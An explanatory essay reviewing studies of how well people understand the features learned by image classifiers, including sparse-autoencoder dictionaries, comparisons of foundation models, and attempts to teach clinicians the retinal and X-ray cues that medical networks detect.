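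Nine networks are too few to establish a trend. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) therefore replaced the participants with a program that measures how similar the new photographs are to the examples. In the preprint, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, the program's scores for the original networks correlated at 0.98 with people's. The team then applied the program to more than 70 million units in 835 networks and found that units in more accurate networks tended to be less interpretable. The networks' average scores all lay between about 0.80 and 0.91, far above chance.

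### Choosing correctly without understanding the unit

People can do well on this test without knowing what a unit responds to. For example, if the nine photographs that activate a unit least all show monkeys, and one of the two new photographs does too, anyone would choose the other one. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) identified this problem in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* and tried to reduce it by choosing weakly activating photographs from the same categories as the strongly activating ones.

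Two years later, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured how much the shortcut can help. They replaced the strongly activating examples with photographs from the middle of the unit's range, which give little or no information about what it responds to. People should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for the convolutional network ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer.

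In the 2023 comparison, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. Subtracting the new baselines reverses the order, because ResNet-50 is 23 points above its baseline and ViT-B/32 is 26.4 points above. But ResNet-50 started from a higher baseline, so it had less room to improve. Dividing each gain by the largest gain possible gives 23/40 for ResNet-50 and 26.4/46.4 for ViT-B/32, or about 57% for both. The baselines are also uncertain by about two points either way. The experiment shows that raw scores from different networks are not comparable, but it doesn't establish which of these two is easier to understand. The automated study of 835 networks copied the same test, so its scores may also be inflated by different amounts for different networks.

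### From neurons to dictionaries

Testing single units may also underestimate how interpretable better networks are, because a feature can be a direction that involves many units. If a more accurate network spreads its features over more units, its individual units will seem harder to interpret even if its features are clearer.

The 2024 study by Colin and colleagues tested this with ResNet50 and an older convolutional network, VGG16. For each of 80 neurons per network, the researchers took the 300 photographs that activated it most. They then used matrix factorization, which approximates a layer's activations as

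*A* ≈ *Z Dᵀ*

Each row of *A* contains the activations for one photograph. The columns of *D*, the dictionary, are ten directions, and *Z* gives the amount of each direction in each photograph. None of the numbers may be negative, so the method can only build activations by adding directions together. The researchers kept the direction that was most often the strongest in the 300 photographs and compared it with the original neuron. They also checked that the directions mattered to the network's decisions at least as much as the neurons did.

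The study recruited 481 people, of whom 392 passed the checks on attention and understanding. With the contrasting photographs matched by category, they chose correctly this often:

| | Single neurons | Dictionary directions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16 | 77.1% | 81.5% |

Single neurons were about equally easy to understand in the two networks, but dictionary directions were easier to understand in ResNet50, which is also the more accurate network (76% against 72% on ImageNet). ResNet50's directions were spread over more neurons, which would explain why its advantage did not appear when neurons were studied one at a time. This is the best evidence from human participants for the rising part of Olah's curve, but it comes from only two networks, and the researchers acknowledge that matching the categories only partly removed the shortcut.

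Other work supports studying directions rather than single neurons. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) used an automated measure of visual similarity among the photographs that most activate a direction. In an early layer of a network trained on CIFAR-10, they found directions that scored higher than single neurons, and they found much the same in recordings from biological visual systems.

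### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

Klindt and colleagues compared several ways of finding directions and found that a sparse autoencoder did worse than grouping similar activations. Sparse autoencoders have since become the leading method, partly because they can learn very large dictionaries of directions. Colin and colleagues used them in the 2026 study, which compared vision transformers. A vision transformer divides a photograph into a grid of small patches, typically 196, and represents each patch by a list of activations. The list has 768 numbers in the study's base-size networks.

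The sparse autoencoder first turns the 768 numbers into 7,680 scores, one for each direction in its dictionary. It keeps the 38 highest scores and sets the rest to zero. It then multiplies each remaining score *z* by its direction *d* and adds up the results:

*a* ≈ *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … (with at most 38 scores above zero)

Training adjusts the scores and the directions to bring the sum as close as possible to the original activations *a*, on patches from about 1.28 million photographs. Because the autoencoder can use so few directions for each patch, it reconstructs the activations best when each direction represents something that often occurs on its own. If yellow feathers and thistles are both common but rarely appear in the same patch, a separate direction for each describes the patches more efficiently than two directions that each mix both. Training doesn't require these directions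 to match human concepts.

However, the dictionaries reproduced only 71% to 90% of the variation in the activations, depending on the network. Participants could not see the rest, which might include a faint pattern that matters only for difficult photographs. The dictionaries also depended partly on chance. When the researchers trained a second autoencoder on each network from a different random start, only about half of the original features had a close match in the new dictionary for two of the networks, compared with 84% for the most stable network.

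### Pointing and describing

The 2026 study no longer had people choose between two photographs. It compared two networks trained on labeled images, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, with four foundation models, which are general-purpose networks trained on very large image collections. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, while CLIP and SigLIP learned to match images with text. All four were the same size as ViT-B.

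The researchers trained a simple linear classifier on top of each network, so that all six could assign ImageNet labels. They chose 559 photographs covering a wide range of categories and, for each photograph, selected the three features that contributed most to each network's label. This gave 545 to 1,305 different features per network. Participants saw each feature as a synthetic image, nine photographs that strongly activate it, and heatmaps showing where in those photographs it is active.

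In the pointing task, participants saw a new photograph and clicked where they expected the feature to be. The score depends on how active the feature is at that spot compared with the rest of the photograph. Let *p* be the share of pixels with lower activation than the clicked one, and *m* the share with activation below the average. The score is

0.5 + 0.5 · (*p* − *m*) / (1 − *m*) if *p* is at least *m*, and 0.5 · *p* / *m* if it is lower.

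Suppose the average activation is at the 70th percentile, so *m* is 0.70. A click at the 85th percentile is halfway from the average to the 100th percentile, so it scores 0.5 + 0.5 · 0.15/0.30, or 0.75. A click at the 35th percentile scores 0.25.

The researchers treat 0.5 as chance because a click on a spot of average activation scores 0.5. But a random click scores lower on average whenever the activation is concentrated in a small area, since most of the photograph is then below average. When *m* is 0.70, random clicks average 0.40. This slightly disadvantages networks with concentrated features, so it can't explain why those networks did best.

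In the describing task, participants wrote one sentence about what the feature represents. A separate copy of CLIP scored how well the sentence matched the relevant parts of the nine photographs, which the researchers call plausibility. They also measured how similar different people's descriptions of a feature were, and asked participants how confident they were on a scale from 1 to 5. The results come from 377 people, who gave about 13,400 answers in the two tasks:

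| | Pointing (out of 100) | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B, labels | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

The differences in plausibility scores are larger than they look, because unrelated descriptions and photographs score 0.19 and the best matches only about 0.35. All four foundation models scored lower than ViT-B on pointing, plausibility and agreement. People were most confident about DINOv2's features, although they pointed to them less accurately and agreed less about them than for any other network. Users may therefore rate explanations as clear without understanding them.

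The size of ViT-B's lead on pointing depends on the method used to locate the feature. The researchers first scored the clicks with heatmaps that record how a feature's activation changes when random parts of the photograph are hidden. When they rescored the same clicks with a different kind of heatmap, ViT-B still came first, with 73.8, but DINOv3 had 72.4 and CLIP 72.2. Both were now ahead of ViT-S, which had 69.2. DINOv2 and SigLIP remained at the bottom.

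The incomplete dictionaries may also have affected the comparison. Colin and colleagues argue that incompleteness can't explain the result, since the dictionaries for ViT-S and ViT-B were equally complete and people still found ViT-B's features easier to locate. But these two networks also had the least complete dictionaries, at just under 72%, against 90% for SigLIP. A dictionary that leaves out more of a network might look clearer because the confusing parts are missing. Repeating the test with equally complete dictionaries for all the networks could check this.

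The way researchers display a feature can also affect how easily people understand it. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), four people and two AI models rated synthetic images for 100 features from sparse autoencoders. They rated images from a newer method as clearer than those from MACO, which Colin's team used. Participants in Colin's study also had photographs and heatmaps, so better synthetic images might not have changed their scores much.

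A high score in either task doesn't mean that someone has understood the feature. Suppose a feature responds to a feather texture that people can't see on a goldfinch's wing. The heatmaps would show participants that the feature is always on the wing, so they could click there and write "wing of a small yellow bird", and both answers would score well. The tasks can show that a feature is confusing or hard to locate, but they could miss a feature people don't understand if it always appears in a familiar place.

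### Is interpretability unrelated to accuracy?

Colin and colleagues concluded from correlations across the six networks that a network's capability is unrelated to its interpretability. ImageNet accuracy had a correlation of −0.48 with pointing, −0.60 with plausibility and −0.48 with agreement. None was statistically significant. Correlations with a test of outlining objects were also negative, from −0.54 to −0.77, while those with a test of grouping parts of the same object were close to zero.

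With only six networks, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.81 to be significant. If the true correlation were −0.60, a study of this size would detect it only about one time in five. The observed −0.60 is compatible with anything from about −0.95, a nearly perfect trade-off, to about 0.4, a moderate positive relationship. The lack of significance therefore doesn't show that accuracy and interpretability are unrelated. The result is some evidence of a trade-off, but not enough to establish one.

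The researchers suggest that foundation models may reach or exceed human performance partly by developing "*superhuman* features", which work well for the task but make little sense to people. If so, better models' features should be at least somewhat harder to understand. That pattern need not appear among foundation models, though, if the kind of training matters more than accuracy. Foundation training might make features both more useful and less familiar, while differences in accuracy among foundation models have no further effect. DINOv3 fits this explanation because it is among the most capable of the six models and has some of the clearest features of the four foundation models.

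The study did not test the superhuman explanation directly. It selected features by how much they contributed to labels on a broad sample of photographs, most of which people could presumably label too. A better test would use photographs that only the network labels correctly, and check whether the features that determine those labels are harder for people to point to and describe than the network's other features.

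### What went with clearer features

Two other properties were more closely related to the scores than accuracy was. One is how local a feature is, meaning how far its activity is concentrated in a small part of the photograph. The researchers measured this from the heatmap values *x* of its *n* pixels:

locality = (√*n* − sum of *x* / √(sum of *x*²)) / (√*n* − 1)

If four pixels each have an activity of 1, the sum is 4 and the square root of the sum of squares is 2, so locality is (2 − 2)/(2 − 1), or 0. If two are equally active and the others are zero, locality is about 0.59, and if only one is active, it is 1. Average locality correlated at 0.91 with pointing, 0.99 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement. This may be because a small active area shows people where to look, whereas someone who sees half a photograph highlighted has to guess what matters.

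A feature that is active in a small area may be easier to point to whether or not people understand it, but that would not explain the correlation with plausibility. Zimmermann and colleagues had looked for a similar relationship among the units of their nine networks and found none. Both results may be right, because Zimmermann and colleagues tested single neurons, and their participants chose between whole photographs and didn't have to locate a feature. DINOv3's training explicitly encourages local features, and Colin and colleagues see this as a promising way to make capable networks easier to understand.

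The other property is agreement with people about broad categories, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider than like grass. On one set of human judgments, this agreement correlated at about 0.85 with all three scores. On a second set, the correlations were between 0.6 and 0.71 and not significant. The scores had no reliable relationship with agreement about fine differences, such as those between two species of butterfly, or with using the same image regions as people. A network trained to use the same regions as people, like the harmonised ones, might therefore still have features that people find confusing.

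These correlations also come from six networks, and the researchers tested many relationships, so a few could be strong by chance. Locality and agreement about broad categories may go together, in which case the study can't separate them.

### How much of the curve holds up?

Evidence on the rising part of the curve is mixed. ResNet50 was clearer than VGG16 once researchers looked at directions, and ViT-B was clearer than the smaller ViT-S. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) also reports, from automated measures, that smaller and less accurate convolutional networks are usually less interpretable. But it reports that vision transformers are usually less interpretable too, though many are very accurate. The 2023 comparison found no rise among networks newer than GoogLeNet, and the automated study found a decline, but both used single neurons.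 None of the experiments with people included AlexNet, so Olah's original example remains untested.

The results fit poorly with the idea that interpretability keeps rising until networks reach human performance. If it did, the most accurate of the nine networks in the 2023 study should have been clearly easier to understand than GoogLeNet. In the 2026 study, foundation models had less clear features than a network of the same size trained on labels. Olah's curve would not predict this unless the foundation models had all passed human performance. Their training may explain the difference better than their overall capability.

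Hardly anyone has tested how well people understand the features of networks that outperform them. In the comparison by Linsley's team, four networks outperformed people on ImageNet, but none of the networks that people judged in these experiments is among them. Colin's team write that foundation models exceed people on many benchmarks, but they did not compare their own six networks with people on the photographs they used. The 835 networks in the automated study may well include some that outperform people. But the program only approximates how people judge similarity, and nobody has checked its scores against people's for such networks.

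Even a clear decline in people's scores would not show that features had become alien, because people would also score badly if the features were muddled or if the dictionary had mixed several together. Advanced features can also be familiar to people. *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (Fel, Béthune and colleagues, 2024) examined 10,000 dictionary features of a ResNet50 and called a feature complex if it became readable only in the network's later layers. Simple features included the colours of grass and sky, while complex ones included ears and other parts of objects, which people recognise easily. Complex features also tended to matter less to the network's decisions, though a feature that matters little on average could still determine how the network classifies a few difficult photographs.

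To tell alien features from muddled ones, researchers could show the same examples to people and a separately trained network, then test how well each predicts the feature's activity in new photographs. If the network succeeded where people failed, the feature would have a definite pattern that people had missed. People would also need time to learn the pattern, since Olah expected alien concepts to take effort. In the 2026 study, participants spent roughly 20 seconds per feature, giving about 35 answers each in 10 to 13 minutes.

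## Can people learn to see what a superhuman classifier sees?

The photographs in the 2026 study by Colin and colleagues mostly showed things that people can already label. Tasks that experts fail at are a better test of whether people can learn something new from a classifier. Two such tasks in medicine are identifying a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina and identifying a patient's recorded race from an X-ray.

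### Sex from a photograph of the retina

The retina is the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Photographs of it show blood vessels branching out from a bright spot, the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. Ophthalmologists examine these photographs for signs of disease. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) trained networks on photographs from 284,335 patients to predict sex, age, blood pressure and other traits, and tested them on about 13,000 other patients.

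The networks predicted sex with an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.97, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The AUC is the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen man's photograph a higher score for "male" than a randomly chosen woman's.

Ophthalmologists can't tell a person's sex from a retina without training. In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues showed 26 ophthalmologists pairs of retinal images, one male and one female, and asked which was male. They chose correctly 51.6% of the time, which is no better than guessing. Because the test used pairs, this figure is directly comparable to an AUC, so Poplin's network would get about 97 out of 100 pairs right.

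Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) noted in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* that nobody had yet replicated the 0.97. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* has since cited a second network with an AUC of 0.93. It also describes a method that doesn't need a network, in which researchers combined measurements clinicians already knew, such as the path of the vessels, the shape of the optic disc and the colour around it, and reached 0.78 in young adults. People can therefore measure some of the signal, but 0.78 is still far below 0.97.

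Poplin and colleagues also made attribution maps. Three ophthalmologists noted what was highlighted in 100 maps per trait, without knowing which trait each map was meant to explain. For sex, 78% of the maps highlighted the optic disc, 71% the vessels, and 50% features the doctors called non-specific. For body mass index, 99% highlighted non-specific features. The maps came from separate, smaller networks that were less accurate than the main one, so they may not describe the network that scored 0.97. Even if they do, pointing to the optic disc is little help to an ophthalmologist who has examined thousands of them without noticing a difference between men and women.

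### Race from an X-ray

In *Reading Race*, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. They define racial identity as a social, political and legal construct and knew of no reliable sign of it in medical images. Networks identified Black patients from chest X-rays with AUCs of 0.95 to 0.99. When the team trained a network on one collection of chest X-rays and tested it on another, the AUC was still 0.96 to 0.98, so the quirks of a single hospital can't explain the result. The AUC was 0.91 for hand X-rays and 0.82 to 0.84 for mammograms.

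The team then checked whether familiar differences between groups of patients could account for this:

| What the prediction used | AUC for Black patients |
|---|---|
| Body mass index | 0.52–0.55 |
| Breast density | 0.54 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Diseases recorded for the patient | 0.57–0.61 |
| Chest X-rays with bone density features removed | 0.94–0.96 |

None of these comes close to explaining the result alone, but a combination of weak cues could. About 45 independent, normally distributed cues, each as informative as the disease records at their best (0.61), would together reach 0.97. So ruling out nameable cues one at a time can't show that the network uses something unfamiliar.

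An attribution map is unlikely to help much here. Banerjee and colleagues report that the networks still performed well when given only part of the image, and when filtering removed some of the coarse or fine detail. If many different regions are each enough to classify the image, highlighting one doesn't identify the cue.

Someone has to be able to check the classifiers, even though medicine doesn't need doctors who can guess race from X-rays. A network that the team had trained only to detect disease contained enough information about race for a simple added layer to predict it with an AUC of 0.86. If such a network used that information to misdiagnose Black patients, a radiologist looking at the same X-rays would have no way to notice.

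### Changing one thing at a time

Attribution maps show at best where a cue is, but people need to know what the cue is before they can learn it. A counterfactual image can show them what it is. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* defines a counterfactual image as an artificial image with minimal, realistic and meaningful changes that lead the classifier to a different decision. For a photograph of a goldfinch, it might be the same photograph with a duller wing bar, which the classifier labels "siskin".

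The changes have to be realistic because counterfactuals, as Yeh and colleagues note, are related to adversarial examples. Without this requirement, the smallest change would often be a faint pattern like the one added to the panda, and people would learn nothing from looking at it.

Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, used a method called StylEx to make such images for eight medical tasks. It relies on a generator, a network that turns a list of numbers into a realistic image. The procedure has four steps:

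1. The researchers train a classifier and continue only if it is accurate enough, with an AUC above roughly 0.8.
2. They train the generator together with an encoder, which turns a real photograph into a list of numbers from which the generator has to recreate it. The generator receives a penalty if its version looks different, and another if the classifier responds to it differently. The second penalty encourages it to reproduce subtle details that the classifier uses.
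3. They raise and lower one number at a time by a fixed amount and record how much the classifier's prediction changes. They favour numbers that change it by more than 0.15 in many images, and drop any that raise the prediction in some images and lower it in others.
4. They show a panel of experts the same image with one of these attributes increased and decreased, as a smooth animation, and ask what changed and why it might matter.

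An attribute counts if changing it shifts the prediction enough, even if the prediction doesn't flip. StylEx is therefore good at finding strong cues but poor at finding weak ones. In the earlier model with 10,000 weak cues, shifting one cue by a standard deviation would change the predicted probability by at most about one percentage point. StylEx would find nothing to show the panel, even though that classifier is very accurate.

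The method also depends on what images the generator can produce. Ideally each number controls one visible attribute, but a number might change two attributes, only one of which affects the classifier. To confirm an interpretation, someone would have to edit that attribute alone. Lang's team treats the attributes as a source of hypotheses and says the method doesn't establish causes.

### What the panel could name

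The panel included engineers, social scientists and a medical specialist for each kind of image. These are some of the changes they saw and how they interpreted them:

| Prediction | Change that raised it | Panel's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Cataract | Spoke-like streaks in the lens | Known sign |
| Low haemoglobin | Less prominent vessels on the white of the eye | Known sign |
| Low haemoglobin | Thicker eyeliner | Probably a confounder |
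| High blood sugar | Paler edge of the eyelid | Possibly a subtle sign of a gland disease |
| High blood sugar | Thinner pale ring around the cornea | Probably due to how patients entered the dataset |
| Male sex, from the retina | More visible vessels in the choroid, the layer behind the retina | Opposite to earlier research |
| Black race, from a chest X-ray | More conspicuous bones | Needs investigation |

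A confounder is associated with both the cue and the label, and can make them correlate even though neither causes the other. Eyeliner doesn't lower haemoglobin, but low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age, who are also more likely to wear eyeliner. Eyeliner also raised the classifier's prediction that the patient was female. Anyone can see and name eyeliner, but ophthalmologists had no reason to treat it as evidence about blood. Part of this classifier's ability may therefore come from having learned an association rather than from detecting details that people can't see.

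The ring around the cornea is harder to interpret. Both the ring and high blood sugar become more common with age, so one would expect a thicker ring to raise the prediction. The panel suspected that the selection of patients had reversed this relationship in the dataset. The photographs came from a screening programme for diabetic eye disease that refers its sickest patients elsewhere, so the older patients who remained may have been unusually healthy. A doctor who learned this cue from the classifier would apply it wrongly in an ordinary clinic.

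For race, the panel thought two other attributes were likely confounders. One was the position of the collarbone, which depends partly on whether staff took the X-ray at the bedside with a portable machine. Conspicuous bones may reflect bone density, but the panel warned against assuming a biological cause, since the dataset doesn't record environmental differences that could affect bones. Banerjee's networks also did nearly as well after the researchers removed bone density features, so someone who learned to recognise race by conspicuous bones would be using a cue that a network doesn't need.

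Researchers can reduce confounding by choosing the photographs more carefully. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, a later paper from Delavari's group, used networks to look for sex differences in diabetic eye disease. According to the Centre for Brain Health, the group matched the men and women for age, ethnicity, severity of disease and blood sugar, so that the network couldn't tell the sexes apart by those differences. But researchers can only match patients on things they have thought of and recorded, and few hospitals record whether a patient wears eyeliner.

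Lang and colleagues also found changes that the experts could not interpret. The experts could see these changes in the animations but couldn't clearly describe them or say why they would matter. Since the panel's job was to describe the attributes, it remains possible that the experts could have learned to recognise some of these in new photographs, even without being able to describe them.

### Teaching ophthalmologists the difference

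Delavari and colleagues tried to teach people to tell male retinas from female ones. They trained a network on only 3,306 photographs of healthy eyes. It had an AUC of 0.66 on one collection and 0.73 on another, performing far worse than Poplin's network but better than ophthalmologists who had not been trained on the task.

They then studied attribution maps and feature visualizations, some of which altered an image of a real retina to make the network more likely to classify it as male or female. The "male" versions gained a sharper optic disc and thick, tube-like structures that resembled blood vessels. In the "female" versions, the disc faded. The team recognized that such pictures are subjective, so they used them only to form 14 specific hypotheses, such as that male retinas have more branching points in their vessels, and then tested these by measuring real photographs.

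Nine of the 14 differences were significant in 100 new photographs, and five of those nine were significant again in another 400. Male eyes had more branching points, more branches, greater total vessel length, more vessel coverage in one quarter of the retina, and a darker area around the optic disc. The second test mattered because it showed that some differences were smaller than they had first appeared. Men averaged 44 more branching points than women in the first set but only 17 more in the second, and a clear difference in the size of the optic disc almost disappeared.

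The training took about 15 minutes. Participants saw a short presentation on the differences and then practised on 50 pairs, with feedback on each one. Before and after the training, they judged 100 pairs without feedback. The table adds the AUCs from the other studies, though these come from different collections of photographs:

| | Correct on male–female pairs |
|---|---|
| 26 ophthalmologists, before training | 51.6% |
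| 26 ophthalmologists, after training | 65.9% |
| 31 people with no experience of retinas, before | 52.0% |
| 31 people with no experience of retinas, after | 66.2% |
| Delavari's network, on two collections | 66% and 73% |
| Known clinical measurements combined | 78% |
| Poplin's network | 97% |

People can therefore learn to do a little of what only a network could do before. The ophthalmologists' experience gave them no advantage before or after the training. Delavari and colleagues compare this with a classic study of determining the sex of day-old chicks, a job thought to take years to learn. When researchers identified a simple distinguishing feature and explained it to novices, the novices quickly did as well as professionals. On this view, the hard part is finding the feature, which a network might help with.

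It is less clear what the participants learned. The study had no group that practised on the 50 pairs without the presentation, so one can't tell how much the explanations helped. People may have learned just from being told the right answers. In that case, a classifier would have been useful mainly because it showed that there was something to learn.

The size of the improvement is another reason for doubt, because some of it could have come from cues that the presentation didn't mention. The five confirmed differences are small. Based on the published effect sizes, someone who counted the branching points exactly and always chose the retina with more of them would be right on only about 58% of pairs. Using all five measurements would give about 65% if they were independent, and probably less in practice, because vessels with more branches also tend to have more branching points and a greater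 total length. Yet people scored 66% by eye. These estimates are rough, and the differences may have been larger in the pairs people judged.

The participants also did better during practice than in the test that followed. In practice, the ophthalmologists scored 74% and the others 80%. The researchers suggest that people may learn while they receive feedback but not retain everything they learned. The practice pairs might also have been easier.

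After the training, participants' scores varied about as much as they would by chance if everyone had the same ability. This could be because everyone had learned much the same rule, and that rule was right only about two thirds of the time. If so, recruiting more talented participants wouldn't help, but better cues might. A network with an AUC of 0.97 would be a more promising source of such cues than one with an AUC of 0.73.

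The cues may not come from the same source in different studies. Delavari's team found that men had more prominent vessels in the retina itself and a darker area around the optic disc. Lang's classifier, which used photographs from the UK Biobank, was more likely to predict "male" when vessels in the layer behind the retina were more visible, and "female" when there was more pigmentation. Both could be right, since a retina may contain many signs of sex. But Lang's panel suspected that the classifier's cues came from differences in short-sightedness or pigmentation between the men and women in that dataset. If so, a person taught from one network might fail on patients from another clinic.

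### Four grandmasters and AlphaZero

The most direct attempt to teach people a superhuman system's concepts was in chess, in the AlphaZero study by Lisa Schut and colleagues that Hewitt and his co-authors cite. The researchers looked for concepts in the form of directions in the program's activations that separated the lines of play it chose from inferior ones from its search. They kept only the concepts that passed two filters.

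A concept had to be new, meaning more typical of AlphaZero's games than of games between people, and teachable to another program. To test teachability, the researchers trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on example positions for the concept and checked whether it then chose the stronger version's moves in other positions. Four grandmasters attempted a set of positions, studied AlphaZero's moves for them, and then attempted new positions involving the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions.

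The results show that such learning is possible, but four players are too few to estimate how much people in general would gain. The second filter also limited the grandmasters to concepts that were fairly easy to learn from examples, so their improvement doesn't show what share of AlphaZero's knowledge people could acquire.

There are reasons to expect less from images than from chess. Everything on a chessboard is visible, and a player who doubts a move can work through the replies to see why the alternatives lose. In a comment on evhub's post, Daniel Filan described something similar in Go, where programs help players review their games by showing the probability of winning after each possible move and how play might continue. Someone studying a retinal image has no moves to work through. They can learn that the retina is male, but nothing in the picture shows why more branches should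 go with being male.

Counterfactual images come closest to letting people experiment with a classifier. Someone could change the vessels in a retinal image and see how the score changes, then do the same with the optic disc. This would show how the classifier behaves, but not why a cue works. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* suggests using such images to train medical professionals. To show that they help, a study would have to compare people who learned from them with people who spent the same time on ordinary labelled photographs.

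Expertise may also matter less with images than in chess. Grandmasters can compare a new idea with thousands of patterns they remember. Ophthalmologists learned to tell male from female retinas no better than people who had never examined one, perhaps because their knowledge of disease had little to do with the new cue.

### New words for what people can't describe

Lang's experts could see some changes but not describe them. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim want to solve this kind of problem with new words. They think a good new word should not be so detailed that people can rarely use it, or so general that it conveys little. "The pattern in photograph 4,071" would be too detailed, and "something about the eye" would be too general.

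Researchers tried the idea on language models. They added a new word to a model's vocabulary and trained only the list of numbers that represents it, until using the word in a request had the intended effect. One such word controlled the length of the model's answers, and another made the answers more varied.

The experiment shows that a new word can give people a convenient way to control a model. But people already understood length and variety, so the model was learning a word for a human idea. Explaining a superhuman classifier would require teaching people a word for a pattern that the classifier detects and they don't yet recognize. This is harder because nobody can adjust a person's brain, as they can a model's parameters, until she uses the word correctly. She has to learn it from examples, as children learn "dog".

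For an image classifier, the examples could come from StylEx. Suppose an attribute changes the texture around the optic disc in a way that nobody can describe. Researchers could call it "brindling", show people animations of retinas with more and less of it, and ask them to sort new photographs by how brindled the retinas are. If people who had separately learned the word sorted the photographs in nearly the same order, they would have a usable concept that met Freiesleben's standard for a human concept, even if its only definition was a set of pictures.

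An approximate description in existing words, such as "texture around the optic disc", can lead people to assume that they already know what it means. A new word avoids this problem, but people can still learn the wrong meaning if the examples have something else in common. If all the brindled retinas happen to belong to older patients, people may learn to recognise age and call it brindling.

### Have people learned the classifier's concept or their own?

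Chris Olah learned features from ImageNet models that help tell dog breeds apart. This is encouraging, but he may have learned breeders' cues that the network doesn't use, or a rough version of a feature that the network applies more precisely. Feeling that one understands a feature doesn't rule out either possibility, since people gave confident but inaccurate answers about DINOv2's features.

People can match a network's accuracy while using quite different cues. Delavari's trained participants did about as well as the network, and the researchers consider this consistent with participants having adopted all the knowledge the researchers had drawn from it. Suppose a person is right on 66% of the pairs and the network on 73%. They would choose the same retina on about 57% of the pairs if they used unrelated cues, but their agreement could be anywhere between 39% and 93%. Researchers would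 have to measure that agreement to learn whether the cues were similar.

A better test would therefore compare people's answers with the classifier's as well as with the patients' actual sex. Someone who has learned the classifier's cue should tend to make the same mistakes, such as calling a man's retina female when it has unusually few branches. Shared mistakes can't prove that the cue is the same, since a blurred photograph might mislead the person and the classifier for different reasons. But if trained people shared no more of the classifier's mistakes than untrained people did, they would probably have learned something else.

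Researchers could get stronger evidence by changing the cue directly. They could show a learner two versions of the same retina that differ in one attribute and ask which looks more male. If she has learned what the network detects, her choices should follow its scores when the attribute affects them, and she should have no preference when it doesn't. If she still chose the version with thicker vessels after the network's score had stopped responding to thickness, "thick vessels" would be her own concept. The most informative images would be those for which her rule and the network's feature give different answers.

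A doctor may not want to learn everything a classifier uses. She could learn from Lang's classifier that pale eyelid edges may go with high blood sugar, which would be useful to know about patients once further studies had confirmed it. She can ignore the classifier's use of eyeliner, but someone who wants to predict when the classifier will wrongly report low haemoglobin needs to know about that too.
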